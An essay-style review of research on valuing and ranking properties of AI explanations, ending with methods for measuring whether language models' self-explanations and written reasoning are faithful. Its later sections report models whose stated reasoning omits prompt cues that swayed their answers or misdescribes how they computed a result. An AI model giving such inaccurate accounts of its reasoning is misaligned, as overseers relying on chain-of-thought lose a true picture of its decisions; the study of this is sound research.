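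The best possible score is also hard to estimate for high-dimensional data such as chest X-rays. No two X-rays are exactly alike, so a reasoner who had memorised the outcome for each one would get a perfect score that wouldn't carry over to new patients. Guo and colleagues deal with this by grouping similar cases and checking that the score holds on cases they had set aside. The estimated maximum then depends on the grouping, and people who see the original scan could exceed it by noticing details that the groups ignore.

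For some decisions, the past is a poor guide. Guo and colleagues mention an investor choosing a start-up that may transform its industry, where records of earlier companies may be little help in predicting how this one will do. They accept that explanations might have a different role in such cases, one that their framework doesn't capture.

The utility function is more contentious because it expresses what people care about. Patients might object that leaving out a biopsy scores 0.5 whether the patient is healthy or has a tumour that nobody finds. The choice of score can also change whether an explanation improves decisions. Suppose the hospital wants to avoid more unnecessary biopsies and raises the score for leaving one out to 0.7. Type B patients, with their 60% risk, should then not have one, so the doctor who overlooked them is now making the best possible decisions and scores 0.725.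 The explanation that draws attention to type B used to add 0.025, but it now subtracts 0.025 if it persuades the doctor to do biopsies on them.

According to Hullman, researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then grade them by another. Participants who followed their instructions exactly can then appear to have used the explanation badly.

When people can't agree on a single utility function, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value under each function in a family and reporting the worst case. If one explanation carries more useful information than another under every function in the family, evaluators can prefer it without agreeing on one function. But the worst case can be uninformative. In the biopsy task, if skipping the biopsy scored more than 0.8, no patient should have one, so information about patients would have no value. Someone has to exclude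 such extreme values to get a useful answer, which means judging which preferences are reasonable.

The same explanation may also serve people who face different decisions. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), a philosophical paper, proposes weighting each decision the listener might face by how likely it is. A bank could then value an explanation mainly by how much it helps loan officers and a little by how much it helps auditors. The paper also notes that speakers usually can't list the possible decisions, and suggests using a general-purpose problem as a stand-in. That problem is again a proxy, although its purpose is clearer than that of most proxies.

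One reader of Hullman's post raised a harder case. An AI counsellor correctly advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it, and explains that the physics department mistreats women. She may then enrol out of indignation, in which case the explanation has made her decision worse as measured by expected regret. But it has also told her something she might care about more than regret. Similarly, the loan officer who overrules a model for using postcodes may lose the bank some money while following a rule the bank thinks important. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the evaluator has specified the wrong decision problem.

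### Reasons that don't concern outcomes

Some reasons for giving explanations would remain even if everyone agreed on the utility function. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) separates reasons based on outcomes from reasons based on fair procedure.

Buijsman argues that accuracy alone doesn't secure good outcomes, because people use the system badly and mistakes are harder to correct when nobody knows the reasoning behind them. This is the first reply to philosophers who think a sufficiently accurate AI needs no explanation. On their view, a patient is better off with an accurate diagnosis nobody can explain than with a less accurate one everybody understands.

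Guo, Ustun and Hullman could accommodate this reply by choosing a longer task. An evaluator could count the errors a bank makes over five years, including those that applicants get overturned, rather than those an officer makes in an afternoon. This would favour explanations that help people contest decisions, a benefit that experiments on single decisions miss, but the experiment would take much longer.

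The procedural reasons are harder to accommodate because they don't depend on better decisions. Buijsman collects several from other philosophers: people should be able to speak up for their own interests and plan their lives around rules they understand, and institutions that hold power over them owe them an account of how they use it. Even if two systems made exactly the same decisions, it would still matter whether the people affected could influence them.

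As it stands, the framework's utility function depends only on the action and the state, so a correct refusal gets the same score whether the applicant received a reason or a form letter. An evaluator could redefine the action as "refuse and give the true reason" and score it higher. But the explanation would then be part of what the bank does rather than information that helps the officer choose, and someone would have to decide how many correct loan decisions a respectful refusal is worth.

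Buijsman admits that the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject an unexplained system if it leads to better results even after accounting for problems in how people use it. Current explanation methods also don't reliably provide what the procedural reasons call for. A strict requirement to explain the AI would therefore exclude it from most high-stakes decisions, which Buijsman thinks goes too far.

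The proposed solution is to require an explanation of the decision and not to use AI for the part that needs explaining. In one system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the AI suggests hypotheses and further tests but doesn't recommend a diagnosis. The doctor can then explain the diagnosis using only the test results. At a health insurer, an AI approves claims that score highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Every customer whose claim is refused can get reasons from the employee who refused it.

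This meets much of the procedural objection without a faithful explanation of any model. However, it works only if the human decision is independent. The insurer's employees know that a claim has reached them because the AI didn't approve it, and that could make them more suspicious. Even if it doesn't, customers with low scores wait longer and face closer scrutiny than others. A customer who asks why is asking about the model, and the employee can't answer by giving reasons for the final decision.

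## The case for letting the task set the order

An insurer's customers and employees need answers to different questions, so an explanation that helps one group may not help the other. Researchers who start from such differences argue that the properties of explanations can only be ranked for a particular purpose.

Guo and colleagues also start from the purpose, but their framework mostly helps a designer who already has explanations to compare. A designer starting from nothing needs to know which properties to aim for. If it turned out that auditors need faithfulness most and hurried loan officers need brevity most, the designer could build for each group and test fewer versions.

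### What experts and investors say they want

Liao and colleagues surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers with investing experience. Participants rated the importance of 12 criteria on a five-point scale. Each expert considered one application, such as lending or medical diagnosis, and rated the criteria separately for six uses of explanations: improving a model, assessing what it can do, making decisions with its advice, adjusting how it behaves, learning about a subject, and auditing. The investors rated the criteria for the last five uses, considering an AI that gives investment advice.

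The table gives the two groups' combined ratings, in the order for decision support.

| Criterion | Decision support | Auditing | All uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveying how certain the AI is | 4.31 | 4.06 | 4.20 |
| Openness about the explanation's own limits | 4.24 | 4.36 | 4.27 |
| Faithfulness | 4.22 | 4.66 | 4.31 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.07 | 3.60 | 3.96 |
| Ability to answer follow-up questions | 4.06 | 3.93 | 3.97 |
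| Actionability | 3.97 | 3.34 | 3.72 |
| Robustness | 3.88 | 3.97 | 4.05 |
| Fit with personal needs and preferences | 3.58 | 2.87 | 3.54 |
| Agreement with prior knowledge | 3.43 | 3.27 | 3.46 |
| Completeness | 3.34 | 4.28 | 3.78 |
| Novelty | 3.18 | 2.73 | 2.93 |
| Compactness | 3.09 | 2.84 | 3.22 |

Many of these differences are too small to draw conclusions from. Liao and colleagues counted a criterion as tied with the leader unless a statistical test gave at least weak evidence of a difference (p < 0.10). By that rule, the first six criteria for decision support are tied, so the survey doesn't show that people who decide with AI advice care more about certainty than about faithfulness. Faithfulness's overall lead of 0.04 points over openness about limits is also negligible. For auditing, though, faithfulness was the only criterion in the top group, and compactness was rated far too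 low for decision support to count as tied.

Of the scores in the table, completeness changed most between the two uses, rising from 3.34 for decision support to 4.28 for auditing, while ease of understanding fell. Faithfulness scored at least 4.10 for every use. The survey therefore supports a moderate version of the view, in which a few properties matter for almost every task and the order of the rest depends on the task.

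The low score for compactness is surprising, since a loan officer may have little time. Liao and colleagues suspect that ease of understanding better captures what people want. An explanation by example can be easy to understand even if it is long.

The experts' ratings varied with the use (p = 0.038) but not significantly with the application. If the application doesn't matter, priorities for auditing a lending model should also suit auditing a hiring model. But only about seven experts considered each application, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference between applications.

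Even with the purpose fixed, the ranking depends partly on who answers the survey. For decision support, experts gave their highest rating to explanations that can answer follow-up questions (4.29), while investors ranked this seventh (3.81). Investors cared much more than experts about explanations that fit their personal needs. Liao and colleagues think current research trends may have influenced the experts.

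### From stated wishes to performance

Participants in the survey only imagined using explanations, and nobody checked whether the ones they favoured would help them. People can misjudge this, as the nursing staff did when they gained confidence from explanations they didn't fully understand.

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) make this objection to the survey in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, although one of them is also an author of the survey. They measure performance instead.

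The argument starts with an example of two people who deal with the same loan model. A refused applicant has to decide what to change before applying again, and may want to see only the most influential factors. A compliance employee has to find out whether the model used an illegal attribute such as gender or race, and may need every detail, because even a small influence can break the rules. The applicant would then put simplicity above faithfulness, and the employee would do the opposite.

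This reversal is modest, because Nofshin and colleagues count an explanation as less faithful if it leaves out minor influences. The applicant doesn't need those, but the factors she sees must still be ones that influenced the decision.

For their experiment, they used explanations that give each input a weight, and made four versions:

- **Faithful:** if you multiply each input by its weight and add up the results, the total predicts the model's output as closely as possible.
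- **Sparse:** only two of the weights differ from zero.
- **Robust:** the weights stay the same from case to case.
- **Sparse and robust:** the same two weights appear every time.

They made the last three versions as faithful as these restrictions allowed, because a list of zeros would be perfectly simple but give people no information. So faithfulness has a special role even here.

In the experiment's three tasks, users had to tell whether the model had relied on a forbidden feature, predict the model's output, or say whether that output would rise or fall if one input changed. Nofshin and colleagues began with simulated users, small decision trees that learned each task from ten examples. They tried 18 combinations of task, model and type of user. The choice of explanation made a clear difference in ten of these, and they repeated four with people.

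Of the 287 participants recruited online, 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving a median of 10 people for each version of the explanation in each condition. Participants made medical decisions about imaginary aliens with the help of an "alien researcher", so they couldn't draw on medical knowledge or their opinions of AI. They studied ten examples and then answered 30 questions.

| Task | Best version in the simulation | All participants | Better-scoring half |
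|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a forbidden feature | Faithful | Faithful beat all the others | Same result |
| Answer "what if" questions | Robust | Robust clearly beat only sparse | Robust also beat faithful |
| Predict outputs | Faithful and sparse, about equally | Faithful beat sparse and robust | Faithful also beat robust |
| Predict outputs under time pressure | Sparse | No clear differences | Sparse beat faithful |

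Of the 17 differences that the simulation predicted, 7 appeared in the data from all participants and 13 in the data from the better-scoring half of each group. None went significantly in the opposite direction. The 13 deserve less weight because selecting people by their scores and then comparing those scores makes differences look more certain than they are. The researchers chose some questions because simulated users had answered them correctly only with the best explanation, so the advantages may be smaller on ordinary cases.

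Nofshin and colleagues give p-values for these comparisons, which don't show how large the advantages were. Scores tended to fall into two groups. In one of the prediction conditions, some people got nearly all 30 questions right and others got about 15, as they would by guessing. An explanation with the right property seems to have helped mainly those who worked out how to use it.

### Why different properties helped

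Faithful explanations helped people spot a forbidden feature because the model often used that feature only slightly. A sparse explanation, which keeps only the two largest weights, would leave it out. People also matched the simulation most closely on this task.

Robust explanations have an advantage on "what if" questions because of the shape of the model. One input, x, contributed 20x + 5 sin(20x) to the output, which is a rising line with waves on top. Near x = 0.16, the curve has a slope of about −80, so a locally faithful explanation suggests that raising x will lower the output. But raising x from 0.16 to 0.66 increases x's contribution from about 2.9 to 16.2, because the overall trend is upwards. A robust explanation gives x a weight of 20, the slope of that trend, and so predicts the right direction.

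But participants' notes show that some people with robust explanations did well by ignoring them and working out rules from the examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that unchanging weights are easy to ignore, which left people free to concentrate on the inputs. If so, robustness helped partly by making the explanations less distracting.

The refused applicant is asking a "what if" question. Nofshin and colleagues thought she might prefer a simple, or sparse, explanation, but robust explanations did better than sparse ones on this task. Even specialists can't safely guess from a task's description which properties will matter most.

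The simulation also varied the user's cognitive budget, the mental effort a user can put into the task. To predict an output, users have to multiply each input by its weight and add the results. The researchers assumed that users with a limited budget would do this only for the two largest weights. Suppose the four results, starting with the largest weight, are −5, +4, +3 and −1. They add up to +1, which means approval, but a user who stops after two gets −1 and predicts refusal. A sparse explanation has only two results to add, so a user who stops after two leaves nothing out.

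The experiment with people used time pressure to simulate a limited cognitive budget. None of the five predicted differences appeared in the full sample, though sparse explanations did beat faithful ones among the better-scoring half of participants. Nofshin and colleagues think differences in cognitive budget may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether compact explanations help people predict a model.

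However, this condition didn't really set simplicity against faithfulness, because the model was simple enough for a short explanation to describe it well. The researchers lengthened the "faithful" version by giving weights to inputs that originally had none. By their own measure, it then disagreed with the model in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for the sparse version. The result suggests that irrelevant numbers hinder people in a hurry, not that such people should accept less faithful explanations.

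All three tasks are about the model. Neither the simulation nor the experiment covers a task like a loan officer's, which is to judge whether an applicant will repay.

### Priorities by role

Deriving priorities from people's roles takes less work. *XAI Desiderata for Ethical AI* (Němeček, Krutský and colleagues, 2025) does this for the kinds of system that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. It assigns each role a main purpose, and each purpose two properties.

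| Role | Main purpose | Priorities besides faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, who develops the system | Improve the model | Actionability, scalability |
| Deployer, who puts it to use | Check its decisions against expertise | Robustness, verifiability |
| Auditor | Check that it complies with regulation | Verifiability, scalability |
| Subject of the decision | Find out how to change the decision | Intuitiveness, actionability |

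Scalability means that a method can explain large models in a practical amount of time, and intuitiveness means that lay people can understand its explanations. "Verifiability" here is how well an explanation can be compared with expert knowledge, which is closer to plausibility than to a check that the advice is correct.

The kind of application adds further priorities, such as verifiability and actionability for decisions about access to loans, jobs or university places. A bank that deploys a lending model would therefore prioritize faithfulness, robustness, verifiability and actionability, four of the six properties, with no order among them. The loan officer has no separate role and presumably shares the bank's priorities, although choosing a system and deciding a case are different tasks.

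Faithfulness applies to every role. In a later version of the work, *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, Krutský, Němeček and colleagues still call an unfaithful explanation "useless at best, and possibly harmful". They let the task set the order only among the other properties.

*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes ordering goals by dependence rather than importance. It argues that some goals make sense only once others are in place. Trust and accountability, for example, depend on faithfulness and robustness. The paper recommends that designers start from the goal, trace what it depends on, identify the parts nobody yet knows how to build, and turn those into research tasks.

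The paper works through two cases, human oversight and legal audits. A person overseeing a system has to notice and correct errors as they happen, which requires enough knowledge of the situation, the power to change the outcome, self-control and suitable intentions. The paper translates these needs into properties such as understandability, actionability and efficiency. A legal auditor has more time but must establish facts about the whole system, such as whether it is fair and protects privacy. Explanations must therefore help the auditor discover things about the system and provide evidence for an audit report.

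Putting a property "first" can mean that it is a prerequisite, or that improving it should take priority over improving other properties. Someone could accept that oversight depends on faithfulness and still prefer a clearer explanation to a slightly more faithful one.

Both role-based proposals come from reasoning about roles and reading the literature, not from observing overseers or auditors at work. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap* describes its diagrams of dependence as one of many possible analyses.

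### Explanatory pragmatism

The philosophical version of the view goes further and makes purpose part of the definition of explainability. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give that audience the information to draw the inferences it needs for a given purpose. On this definition, a system is explainable only relative to a particular audience and purpose.

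Nyrup and Robinson apply this to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness. Its developers called it interpretable because it was a simple formula with nine inputs, including activity in known areas of the brain. Nyrup and Robinson agree that this makes the model highly explainable to neuroscientists who want to compare it with earlier research. But that doesn't make it explainable to a family considering whether to withdraw life support.

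Their definition is about what the audience should be able to do, which may differ from what the audience wants. By this standard, the ratings that Liao and colleagues collected are at best indirect evidence. An investor may not ask for an explanation that reveals the limits of an AI's advice, but may still need one to avoid a bad investment.

One objection is that almost anything could then count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson discuss a patient whom an AI predicts will not wake from a coma. If the explanation only has to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, and they believe in astrology, the positions of the stars might explain the prediction well.

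Nyrup and Robinson accept this but reply that coherence is rarely the only purpose. Relatives normally also need a story that is at least partly true, and giving them only a comforting one would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative. They think it is better to argue openly about which purposes matter than to hide that argument in a definition of "good explanation".

The reply works, but it brings back much of the disagreement that the view seemed to resolve. Someone who puts faithfulness first can now say that knowing how the model actually reached its output should be one of an explanation's purposes whenever a model affects people's lives. Nyrup and Robinson don't say how to settle such disputes or how to weigh one purpose against another, and leave both to ethical argument.

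Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) have since revised the theory in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, which treats explanation as an interaction instead of a transfer of information. They apply this to feature attribution, interface design and classroom lessons about AI, and argue that an explanation's quality depends on people's goals, tools and circumstances as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness. This makes it harder to rank properties in advance. A brief first answer may be enough for a loan officer who can ask for more detail, but the same answer on a printed form might leave out too much.

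### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act also distinguishes between people's roles. Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The article mentions tools for interpreting the output only as an example of what may help. Krutský and colleagues note that experts dispute whether the act requires explanation methods at all.

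Article 86 lets people affected by certain decisions demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, such as one that assesses whether individuals should get credit. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

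Neither article ranks the properties. "Clear" suggests that the explanation should be understandable, and "main elements" suggests that it need not be complete. A false account of the AI's role would hardly satisfy Article 86, but the article doesn't specify how closely an explanation must match the model's workings. The US credit rules are more explicit about this.

The EU changed the timetable in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, the main obligations, including Article 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses such as lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The guide records no change to the wording of Article 14 or Article 86.

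Article 86 is in a different chapter. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable and doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it's unclear whether a refused borrower can use the right before then.

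### What one study can teach the next

If every task needs its own ranking, a result about auditing loans may not apply to auditing job applications. Researchers would have to fill in Doshi-Velez and Kim's imagined table one cell at a time, and each cell would be expensive.

Nofshin and colleagues argue that findings about explanation properties apply to new tasks better than findings about particular methods. One earlier study found that LIME was best for "what if" questions, while another found that a method based on typical examples did best. Neither result shows why the method did well, so neither helps much with a new task. If researchers know that faithfulness helps people notice small but forbidden influences, they can expect any method that reveals such influences to help, whether the forbidden feature is gender in lending or age in hiring.

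On this account, results carry over between tasks that share the relevant features. The survey by Liao and colleagues suggests some of these features. Participants tended to value ease of understanding when time or effort was limited, and robustness and completeness when they wanted knowledge that would apply to many cases. Another relevant feature is whether the question is about the model or about the applicant. A designer could describe a new task in these terms and start from results on similar tasks.

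The model matters as well as the task. In one simulation, users had to spot a forbidden feature in a model that always used every input, so the answer was always yes and all four versions of the explanation did equally well. The choice of explanation made no clear difference in eight of the 18 combinations. So even a good ranking for a task may be irrelevant for a particular model.

Results also carry over only if studies define a property the same way. Nofshin and colleagues cite a survey that found more than 20 formulas for robustness alone.

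Simulations can reduce the amount of testing with people by ruling out explanations that are unlikely to help anyone, but they depend on assumptions about people. The simulated users in this study all learned in the same way, whereas some of the real participants never found a workable strategy. In the forbidden-feature task, people did better than the simulation because they tended to treat any nonzero weight as a sign that the model had used the feature, while the simulation's decision trees set the threshold too high.

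Even with a reliable ranking, the designer would still have to produce explanations that match it. Nofshin and colleagues could do this because they had written the models themselves and knew the formulas. They also tried generating explanations at random and keeping those that scored best on a property. This method would also work for unknown models, but the explanations it produced were too alike to be useful.

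The view may also be impossible to disprove. If faithfulness helps in one audit but not in the next, defenders of the view can always say that the second audit was a different task. To prevent this, researchers would have to describe the relevant features of a new task and predict the best property before testing it. Nofshin and colleagues did this when they moved from simulated users to real ones, but the task and the model stayed the same. A stronger test would use the results from one task to predict how the properties rank in another.

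## Can faithfulness be measured in language models?

Nofshin and colleagues could read faithful explanations off the formulas they had written, but nobody can do that with a language model. A developer who wants to put faithfulness first must generate several explanations and keep the most faithful one, or train the model to write more faithful ones. Both methods require a way to score faithfulness. Without one, the developer will probably choose explanations by something easier to measure, such as their length or how much people like them. Ranking faithfulness first would then have no effect on the explanations the loan officer reads.

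### Deleting what the explanation names

The usual test treats an explanation as a claim about which parts of the input mattered. Suppose the bank's model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 80%, and the explanation cites her short credit history and low savings. A tester runs the model once without those two facts and once with only those two facts. If the estimate drops to 35% in the first run and is still 76% in the second, the explanation does well. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures of this kind. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes without the parts that the explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency is how well those parts alone reproduce the output.

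In 2020 they found that tests of faithfulness depended on three assumptions, and they left it to later work to judge whether these were true:

- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- The prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

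If the model assumption is true, a tester can check a set of rules that imitates a model by counting how often the two agree. If the prediction assumption is true, a method that explains two nearly identical cases differently is unfaithful, so testing robustness also tests faithfulness. Deletion tests depend on the linearity assumption.

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in *From Plausible to Actionable* that none of the three holds for language models.

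They object to the model assumption because a language model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. If an unchanged model rejects an applicant on Monday and approves her on Tuesday, a tester can learn very little about its reasoning from a single comparison of outputs. Testers can manage this problem by running the model many times. But the assumption was already doubtful, because Lakkaraju and Bastani had proved that an explanation can match every output and still mislead.

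The prediction assumption fails because a model may treat inputs differently even when they look the same to a person. Removing a comma can change the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change it, so the request may change the decision it is supposed to explain.

Their objection to the linearity assumption is more serious. A model may still predict the sentiment of a review after testers remove every word that expresses sentiment, because it falls back on what it learned in training. Testers can't easily tell whether the explanation was false and those words never mattered, or whether the words did matter and the model reached the same answer another way without them. Deletion can also leave text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer.

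Alternative routes to the same answer can make deletion tests misleading even in simple cases. If a short credit history and low savings would each be enough for a refusal, deleting either one changes nothing, so a tester would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an arithmetic example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. A model explains that the square root of 144 is 12 because 12 × 12 = 144. If a tester deletes that step, the model still answers 12, perhaps because it has also memorised the fact.

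### Predicting the model's next answer

Another approach leaves the original input unchanged and tests whether readers can use the explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied it to explanations in ordinary language. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it answered no. Only about 80% of readers' expectations were right, on questions where guessing would give 50%. An explanation's precision, meaning the share of these expectations that were right, did not correlate with how plausible people found it.

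That 80% is hard to interpret, because readers might have predicted many of the answers without any explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure the improvement, by comparing an observer's predictions with and without the explanation. Their score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

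If the observer's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.30. The observer's errors fall from 30 to 21 per 100 predictions. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives the same score because it also removes three in ten errors. A score of 1 means the explanations allow perfect prediction, and a negative score means they cause more errors than they prevent.

Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six datasets describe people, and the models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, whether an employee would leave, or whether a bank customer would open a savings product. The seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the first six, the paired cases differ in at most two features. Taking both cases from the dataset avoids the impossible people that editing can create,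 such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

Five language models acted as observers. The 18 models' overall scores ranged from 11% to 37%, but scores varied a lot between datasets. The average was 43% on the diabetes questions and 6% on the car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30% on the car dilemmas, so observers would have done better to ignore its explanations.

This design avoids much of what Herrewijnen and colleagues object to, because it deletes nothing and lets two features change together. Three different wordings of the prompt gave one model similar scores, between 26% and 30%. Randomness limits what any explanation can achieve, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives inconsistent answers. For two models, Mayne and colleagues calculated the score of an imaginary observer who always knew the model's most likely answer. It was 78% for one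 and 91% for the other. Both models actually scored about 35%, so most of the shortfall wasn't due to randomness. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss this kind of test in detail. They set simulatability aside in a footnote because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

The smallest model's explanations misled all five observers 15% of the time, compared with about 6% to 9% for the leading commercial models. One such explanation came from GPT-5.2 in the car dilemma described earlier, where its answer contradicted its stated principle once the sexes were swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar reason and made the same reversal. Each model answered each question only once, so some reversals in the study must be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the same reversal in two models.

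In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000. Its explanation mainly cited her occupation and mentioned neither race nor marital status, yet it predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise the same. Because both features changed, the test can't show which of them mattered. Over the whole income dataset, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, and weren't hiding bias. That is reassuring on average, but an auditor would still want to know about individual cases like the executive's.

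### When another model writes the explanation

An observer might do better with any sensible explanation, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for each.

| Family of the model being predicted | With its own explanations | With another family's explanations |
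|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better in every family. One pair of answers shows why. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in a sales job would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had only just joined, while Sonnet stressed her low pay and junior position for her age and education. The researchers then described a woman who had been there longer and had a further degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that this woman would stay, while Sonnet again predicted leaving. All five observers predicted both models' new answers correctly when they had each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were switched.

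Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making. This counts against one of the reasons Herrewijnen and colleagues give for doubting self-explanations, that a model has no information about how it produced its output. But the advantage is only two to four percentage points, and another model's explanation gave 88% to 95% of the benefit. An NSG of 35% is therefore mostly not a measure of self-knowledge. The explanations can still be true, since one model can describe another correctly, particularly if the two reason alike.

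Some of the benefit may not come from the reasons the explanations give. Without an explanation, observers expected the model to change its answer too often. One observer, Qwen3-32B, predicted a new answer in 39% of the cases where the model gave the same one. With explanations, this fell to 20%. An explanation that only sounded committed to its answer might have a similar effect. The better observers also gained less. I calculated from each observer's accuracy that, with explanations, the three weaker ones made about a third fewer errors and the two stronger ones just under a quarter fewer.

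*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found the same pattern. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger model's by about 15, and the gain depended heavily on how Hong and Roth constructed the follow-up questions. An NSG therefore depends on the model, the questions and the observer. Hong and Roth found that explanations also helped people, whereas Mayne and colleagues tested only language models as observers.

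### Could an explanation predict without being true?

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) argues that a completely faithful and complete explanation would let an observer predict the model, so failure to predict is a sign that something is missing. But an explanation can help an observer predict the model without being faithful to it. In the paper's hypothetical example, an explanation method just writes essays about calculus. If the model usually gets calculus right, the essays help an observer predict its answers, though they contain nothing about the model. To avoid this problem, *ALMANACS* uses questions without objective answers. In tests on two small models of the time, no explanation method consistently led to better predictions than having no explanation.

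Barez and colleagues describe a real example, an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One process in the model worked with rough magnitudes, much like a lookup table, while others did the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model generated a description of carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. That description predicts the model's answers to other sums very well, but it is wrong about how the model reached them.

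The same could happen at the bank if the model relies on postcode but its explanations cite income, which tends to be lower in the postcodes it marks down. An observer who trusts the explanation will often predict correctly when two applicants differ in both, but will fail when they differ only in postcode. The NSG averages over both kinds of pair, so a false explanation can still get a positive score. An auditor who suspects the model relies on postcode would do better to look only at pairs that differ in postcode and nothing else.

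An observer can also fail to predict a model's output from a true explanation. The bank's formula with several thousand coefficients describes the model perfectly but would help few observers. The NSG therefore reflects both how faithful an explanation is and how easily the observer can use it. That may be an advantage for decision support, but it makes the score a poor basis for ranking explanations by faithfulness alone.

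How well prediction tests measure faithfulness depends on how faithfulness is defined. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, counts reasoning as faithful if the model's behaviour on altered inputs matches the rule stated in the reasoning. Under that definition, testing whether the reasoning predicts the model's behaviour comes close to measuring faithfulness directly. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) instead defines faithfulness as a relation between the model's internal states and its visible reasoning. Under this definition, a model's explanation that it added two numbers by carrying the one would be unfaithful if it had computed the sum another way. A refused applicant mostly needs the first kind of faithfulness, because she wants to know what would change the decision, while a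 developer repairing the model may need the second.

### Does written reasoning drive the answer?

Some papers assume that the reasoning a language model writes before its answer is faithful, meaning that it records how the model decided. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on such reasoning from 2024 and 2025. In about 22% of them, the method or the safety argument depended on this assumption. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

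Early evidence was discouraging. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. Models often picked that position even when it was wrong, and never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. Later tests put a suggested answer in the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans used a different set of cues and found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time. These rates evidently depend on the cue as well as the model. Mayne and colleagues add that these tests stop working as models learn to resist the cues, because the tests can only check whether a model discloses a cue that influenced its answer.

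Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may not be false, either. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of a hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. They found a significant effect even where the reasoning never mentioned the hint, and suggest that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Only 36% of the mentions reported by the language model they used to detect them were real, and it caught only 31% of the real ones. The findings still held when the researchers kept only cases without the hint's wording. The distinction may matter little to a loan officer, because reasoning that leaves out the postcode is misleading whether it is called incomplete or unfaithful.

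Barez and colleagues ask for more than an honest mention. They say each step should matter to the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, and the reasoning should include every critical cause and be sound. The soundness requirement is odd because, as they admit, a model can reason badly, and a faithful account of bad reasoning would be unsound. They also warn that editing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes has the same weakness as deleting inputs. The edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer might change only because the text is strange.

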